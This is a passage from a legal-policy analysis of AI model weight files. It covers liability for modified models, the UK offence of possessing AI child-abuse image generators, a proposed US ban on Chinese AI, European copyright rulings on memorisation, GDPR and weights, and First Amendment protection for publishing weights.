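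Under existing liability law, a court might find the hospital, the hobbyist who modified the model, or the original developer responsible, depending on what each did. The SAFE AI Act's proposed liability rule would hold the developer liable for some unintended actions, but the hobbyist's changes would make it harder to tell who counts as the developer. If the hospital had removed a safeguard itself, it would be unfair to hold the original developer responsible for that decision alone.

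A more practical rule could apply when someone publishes a modified version, regardless of how much computing power they used. The publisher would have to identify the original model, describe the change and disclose whether they had removed its safeguards. Large producers of modified models could also have to test for serious dangers. Hosts could then refuse versions without this information. People who shared files privately could ignore the rule, but businesses would be less likely to use a dangerous version unknowingly.

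## Possessing a weight file: criminal, copyright, privacy and speech law

Most AI laws place duties on companies that train models or offer them to others, and hardly any on someone who only keeps a weight file on a drive. Older kinds of law can still apply to that person. Criminal law can forbid possessing certain files, copyright law can treat a file as an unlawful copy, and privacy law can give people rights over information about them in the file. In the United States, the constitutional protection of speech limits what lawmakers can forbid.

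### Britain's offence of possessing an image generator

Britain has passed a law making it a crime to possess one kind of model. Section 72 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* covers things made or adapted to create child sexual abuse images, or to make them easier to create. Making, adapting, possessing, supplying or offering to supply one is an offence, with a maximum sentence of five years in prison. "Thing" includes electronic information and services, so the offence covers both a weight file on a laptop and a website that runs the same model for customers.

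Before the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, UK law prohibited making or possessing child sexual abuse images, including AI-generated ones, but not the models used to generate them. According to the government's factsheet on the Act, offenders were training ordinary models further on abuse images or on the likeness of a particular child, and some sold the results. The Internet Watch Foundation, a charity that works to remove such material online, found a web page with links to models that depicted 128 named victims.

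Prosecutors have to show what somebody made or adapted the model for, but not that the holder ever ran it. That purpose is difficult to tell from the weights alone, so the model's name, its training data or a seller's description may be better evidence. An ordinary image model should fall outside the offence even if somebody could misuse it, and according to the factsheet the offence will not criminalise AI developers. But section 72 has no separate exemption for developers, so their protection depends on how courts interpret "made or adapted". A model stripped of all its refusals is a harder case, because its maker adapted it to answer every kind of request.

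Holders have a defence if they prove that they did not know what the file was and had no cause to suspect it. This could matter to someone who downloads a merged model without knowing what went into it. People who received a file without asking for it also have a defence if they did not keep it for an unreasonable time. A hosting platform is not liable for a file that a user uploaded if the platform did not know what the file was and removed it promptly after finding out.

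Other defences protect police investigations, the intelligence services and the communications regulator, Ofcom. The Act also lets a minister permit suitable organisations to possess these generators for purposes such as testing. Without that permission, testers could break the law, because checking whether a model can produce an illegal image may mean producing one. The government's announcement, *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source*, presents authorised testing as a way for companies to check their safeguards.

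The possession offence may not yet be in force. The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* became law on 29 April 2026, but under section 255 most of it takes effect only when a minister sets a date. The law firm DWF reports in *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) that only certain provisions took effect on 29 June. In late August, the official text of Part 5 still marked section 72 as "prospective".

Parliament treated "nudification" tools, which produce fake nude pictures of people, differently. The government's overview of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* describes a separate offence of making, adapting or supplying them, but does not mention possession.

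### Finding a file that nobody shares

Police are unlikely to notice someone who downloads such a model once and never shares anything. They are more likely to find the file while investigating something else, such as a seller whose records identify customers or an illegal image that the holder sent to someone. Prosecutors can then charge the holder with possessing the model even if they cannot prove that it produced any image.

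The Act also lets border officers require travellers to unlock devices that the officers reasonably suspect contain abuse material. Software then takes about 15 seconds to check a device against a police database of known images. In trials, officers examined 44 devices with their owners' consent, and about 31 (70%) produced useful intelligence. A third of that intelligence concerned child protection. We probably can't infer much about travellers in general from these rates, because the trials were small and officers may have approached people they already suspected.

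The scan finds only images that are already in the database, so it would miss a generator on a laptop with no known images. Police could add the digital fingerprints of known generators, but compressing or retraining a model changes its fingerprint. A full forensic search is more likely to find the file. According to the factsheet, if a traveller refuses without reasonable cause to unlock a device, police can seize it and then carry out a full search.

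Enforcement therefore depends mostly on the holder dealing with other people or crossing the border. The offence probably disrupts the trade in these models more than it helps authorities find people who keep them privately, though the threat of prison may deter some of those people.

### A ban based on where a model came from

In January 2025 Senator Josh Hawley proposed a US ban based on a model's origin instead of its purpose. His bill, the *Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act of 2025*, would prohibit importing AI technology or intellectual property developed or produced in China, starting 180 days after enactment. In *Hawley Introduces Legislation to Decouple American AI Development from Communist China*, the senator's office links the bill to the release of DeepSeek, which had alarmed investors that month.

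If importing includes downloading, the ban would cover a student who downloaded DeepSeek R1 from a foreign server for a harmless project. It is less clear whether the ban would apply if the student copied the file from a computer already in the United States. A ban on imports also differs from a ban on possession, because someone who downloaded R1 before the ban began would not have imported it unlawfully.

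In *The Hawley Act Threatens AI Innovation*, Gupta and Reddie (2025) call the bill sweeping and argue that it could hurt America's technical lead. Like the British offence, the bill would be hard to enforce against individuals who did not share their copies.

The Senate sent the bill to its Judiciary Committee on the day Hawley introduced it, and the bill-tracking site wtfvote.us lists no later action. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027.

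Neither the British offence nor Hawley's ban requires proof that anyone misused a model. The British offence depends on why somebody made the file and on what the holder knew or should have suspected. Hawley's ban would apply regardless of a person's purpose, to a cancer researcher as much as to a criminal.

### Is the file an unlawful copy?

A weight file might also be unlawful because of the model's training data. Two courts considered this question within a week of each other in November 2025 and reached different results.

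In England, the photo agency Getty Images sued Stability AI over Stable Diffusion, an image-generation model. Getty dropped its claim about the training because it had no evidence that the training took place in the UK (Tobitt, 2025). It still argued that the weights were an "infringing copy" that Stability AI had brought into the country, because making them in the UK would have infringed Getty's copyright (Adde, 2026).

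Mrs Justice Joanna Smith gave the High Court's judgment in *Getty Images -v- Stability AI* (2025) on 4 November. The law on infringing copies applies to "articles", and she held that an article can be intangible, as Ives, Houston and Barker explain in *Mining the copyright aspects of Getty Images v Stability AI*. A downloaded file can therefore be an infringing copy, just as a disc can. But she found that Stable Diffusion's weights were not an infringing copy, because they had never contained or stored copies of Getty's photographs.

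A week later a Munich court ruled against OpenAI in a case brought by GEMA, which collects royalties for German songwriters and music publishers. According to Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI*, the court found that two versions of the model behind ChatGPT contained song lyrics that users could extract. The court considered it irrelevant that the model stored the lyrics as probability values spread over its parameters. It ordered OpenAI to stop reproducing the lyrics and to stop storing them on computers in Germany.

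EU law allows copying for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large amounts of material. OpenAI relied on this exception, but the court held that it covers copies made for analysis but not copies that remain in a finished model.

The two rulings conflict less than their results suggest. The law firm Burges Salmon points out that Getty did not claim that Stable Diffusion stored copies of its photographs. GEMA could show ChatGPT repeating the lyrics, but Grünecker's *AI and Copyright Law* notes that Getty seems to have been unable to show nearly identical output. A model can learn from millions of works and memorise only a few of them, so both courts could be right about the evidence in front of them.

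### What a model can memorise

The Munich court went further in July 2026, when it ruled against Suno, a service that generates music, in a case about six compositions. *Klage der Gema* (Rath, 2026) reports that Suno must pay damages. Conventus Law reports that GEMA entered 338 prompts containing lyrics, a title and a style, but nothing about the melody or harmony, and repeated identical prompts between 4 and 176 times. GEMA argued that the generated music could resemble the originals so closely only if the model had stored them.

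Suno replied that its parameters could not hold even 1% of the training data. That is plausible for many models, but a limit on total capacity does not show that a particular song is missing. The models in O'Brien and colleagues' filtering experiments each take up about 14 GB at two bytes per parameter, or about 0.6% of the size of their roughly 2,200 GB of training text. A song lyric of 2,000 characters would need only about one seven-millionth of such a file.

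The court compared the model to a JPEG picture or an MP3 recording, which also discards some of the original and still counts as a copy. The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026) reports this comparison and describes the ruling as directly contradicting Getty. The comparison works well for a song that the model reliably reproduces, but less well for one that appears once in 176 attempts, because an MP3 file plays the same song every time.

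Legal scholars also disagree. Okoń's *Memorization of Copyrighted Works by AI Models Under EU Law* describes the Munich view as prevailing in German and international scholarship. A minority argues that memorised works fall outside copyright's reproduction right because nobody can identify a particular work within the parameters. Wolters Kluwer's *Copyright in Formaldehyde* notes that collecting and preparing training data clearly involves ordinary copies, but that the developer can delete those afterwards and keep only "a huge matrix of weights".

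| | Getty v Stability AI | GEMA v OpenAI | GEMA v Suno |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works | Photographs | Nine song lyrics | Six compositions |
| Evidence of memorised works | Getty did not claim that the weights stored copies | ChatGPT repeated the lyrics | Repeated prompts produced similar music |
| Ruling on the weights | Not an infringing copy | Contain unlawful copies | Contain unlawful copies |

### The appeals and what they mean for holders

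Higher courts may change these answers. IPKat's *Permission to appeal granted in Getty Images v Stability copyright claim* reports that Mrs Justice Smith gave Getty permission to appeal in December 2025. Getty argues that a file can be an infringing copy without containing a copy of anything. Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions* reports that the case went to the Court of Appeal in 2026, but no judgment appears to have been reported. OpenAI's appeal is pending before Munich's higher regional court and seems likely to focus on memorisation, according to MLex's *OpenAI appeal of German copyright ruling looks to focus on 'memorization' question*.

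The EU's Court of Justice may not settle the matter soon. The Munich court decided not to refer its questions there. The European Audiovisual Observatory notes that the Munich court mentioned a pending Hungarian case in which the Court of Justice would clarify them. In that case, a publisher sued Google over its Gemini chatbot. On 3 November 2026, an adviser to the Court recommended in *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (Szpunar, 2026) that it decline to answer the questions about training. There was no evidence that Google had trained Gemini's models on the publisher's articles. Szpunar still considers that training involves copying protected works, but he called some of his views on training provisional. His advice, summarised in *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2026), does not bind the judges.

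All three defendants were developers. Even if Getty won, English law would protect many ordinary holders. Under the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988, possessing an infringing copy is unlawful only in the course of a business, and only if the holder knows or has reason to believe that the copy infringes. A person who kept Stable Diffusion at home for their own use would not break the rule, but a design studio might.

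The Munich view could affect more people, because if a weight file contains a lyric, every download copies the lyric, even if the holder never asks the model about music. German law lets individuals make some copies for private use, unless the source is obviously unlawful, but businesses cannot rely on this exception.

It also affects files and services differently. OpenAI can run a model from servers outside Germany and block the lyrics in its answers. A German company with an open-weight model that had memorised the same lyrics would have them on its own computers, and filtering the answers would not remove that copy. The company's liability would depend on the contents of the file, whatever it used the model for.

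### Does the file contain personal data?

A model can memorise people's addresses as well as songs. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people rights over their personal data (information that relates to them), including a right to have it erased in some circumstances. Those rights apply to a weight file only if the file contains personal data.

Hamburg's data protection commissioner argued in a July 2024 discussion paper that large language models do not contain personal data. Training breaks text into tokens and stores mathematical relationships between them, so the commissioner saw no information in the weights that related to an identifiable person. On this view, merely storing a model is not processing personal data. The GDPR still applies to training and to a system's inputs and outputs. If a chatbot reveals a person's address, that person can complain about the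 answer but cannot demand that the operator erase anything from the weights.

The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, took a different position that December in Opinion 28/2024. It concluded that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous, and that regulators have to judge each case. A model counts as anonymous only if there is an insignificant likelihood that anyone could extract personal data about people in the training set directly from the model, or obtain it through queries, whether on purpose or by accident. Regulators should consider all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use.

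The same weights might therefore count as anonymous while a company keeps them on a restricted server and as personal data once it publishes them. The Board contrasts a model available only to employees with a public one, which an unknown number of people can attack with unknown methods. If a model reveals a patient's name once in every million attempts, a host could notice and stop someone making millions of requests, but a private holder could leave a computer running for weeks. Holders can also examine the weights directly, which users of a hosted service cannot.

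The Board's opinion guides regulators, but courts make the final decision. The opinion is more convincing than Hamburg's paper on the main point, because if somebody can reliably get a person's address out of a file, how the file encodes it should not matter much to that person. Hamburg's approach does have the practical advantage of directing complaints to organisations that can do something about a model's answers.

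### Erasing a person from every copy

If the weights do contain personal data, each organisation that decides how to use a copy can have its own duties under the GDPR. The right to erasure has exceptions, for example for some scientific research, but where it applies, different holders could have to do different things:

| Holder | What a successful erasure request could require |
|---|---|
| Host of a closed model | Block the information in answers and, if that is not enough, alter or replace the model |
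| Developer that published the weights | Correct its own copies and take reasonable steps to inform others who use the data |
| Hospital with its own copy | Correct or replace that copy |
| Person using a copy only at home | Probably nothing |

Removing one person's information from a model is much harder than deleting a row from a database. The developer can retrain without the relevant documents, which is expensive, or train the finished model not to repeat the information. The second method may only hide the information, as refusal training does with dangerous knowledge. A filter on a hosted service is cheaper, but the information stays in the weight file.

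Under the GDPR, an organisation that must erase personal data it has made public must also take reasonable steps, given the available technology and the cost, to tell others about the erasure request. For published weights, Moonshot could post a notice and contact the hosts it knows, but the law would not require it to reach everyone who has a copy.

The last row of the table follows from an exemption for purely personal or household activities. The exemption would normally cover a person who keeps a model at home to help with letters. They would probably lose it if they uploaded the file for anyone to download, or used the model in a business.

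The Board also considered models that a developer had trained unlawfully. A company that adopts such a model should check, to an appropriate degree, how the developer obtained the data. A hospital, for example, cannot assume that a model is lawful because it is free to download. In serious cases, a regulator could order that the model itself be deleted.

How privacy law applies to a weight file depends first on what the file contains, but also on who can extract the information and what the holder does with it. A hospital and a person at home can therefore have very different duties even if their files are identical.

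### Is publishing weights protected speech?

The US First Amendment protects freedom of speech, and courts are especially suspicious of laws that require government permission before publication. If publishing weights is speech, a licensing law such as the proposed MONITOR Act would have to overcome that suspicion.

Supporters of open weights rely on a 1990s dispute over encryption. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, wanted to publish an encryption program he had written as a graduate student, and the government treated publication online as an export that needed a licence. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), an appeals panel held that his source code was protected expression, because programmers use code to explain ideas to one another. It struck down the licensing rules because they gave officials too much discretion and applicants too little access to a court. The full court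 withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules before the rehearing. *Bernstein* is therefore not binding precedent, but another appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) that the First Amendment protects source code.

Weights are harder to fit into this argument. People write source code partly for others to read, while a training process produces weights that nobody can read as text. But researchers study weights to learn how models work, and publishing them is often part of sharing scientific results. The judges in *Bernstein* expressly declined to hold that all software is expressive.

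Even if weights are speech, the government can regulate what they do. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), an appeals court accepted that a program for unlocking copy-protected DVDs was speech and still upheld an order against posting it online. Because the order targeted the program's function, the court applied a less demanding test. The restriction had to serve a substantial government interest unrelated to suppressing ideas, without restricting much more speech than necessary. A narrow ban on publishing models that can design a pandemic virus might pass that test, but a ban on every Chinese model would be less likely to, since many of those models pose little danger.

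Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech but argues that any system for licensing them should include First Amendment protections anyway. This is sensible for lawmakers who do not want to wait years for an answer, because a court could strike down a licensing law that lacks them after developers and regulators had come to depend on it.

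In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court set rules for a state board that had to approve films before cinemas could show them. The board had to decide within a short, fixed period. To stop a film, it had to go to court and prove that the law did not protect the film, and judges had to rule promptly. If the same rules applied to weights, a regulator could not block a model by never finishing its review.

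They would also put the regulator under pressure, because testing a model thoroughly takes time and can be inconclusive. If the regulator had to prove the danger and could not, the developer could publish the model, which can't be undone, whereas a wrongly delayed release can still go ahead later. Congress could account for this by allowing a somewhat longer review for the most capable models while keeping a firm deadline and a judge's decision at the end.

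A holder's intentions matter little to whether they have a right to publish the weights. A court would look mainly at what the government wanted to restrict and why, so a developer with bad motives could have the same right as one with good motives.

Keeping a file at home raises a separate constitutional issue. In *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969), the Supreme Court held that a state could not punish a man merely for having obscene films in his house. In *Osborne v. Ohio* (1990), it allowed a ban on possessing child pornography, partly because such a ban protects the children in the pictures. In *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002), it rejected a ban on sexual images that appeared to show children but involved no real child.

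An American version of Britain's possession offence would therefore be easiest to defend for models trained on real abuse images or made to depict a particular child. It would be harder to defend for models that depict only imaginary children, which the British offence also covers. If courts decided that weights are speech, a law against keeping an ordinary open-weight model at home would have to overcome *Stanley*. Otherwise, Congress would have much more freedom to ban possession.
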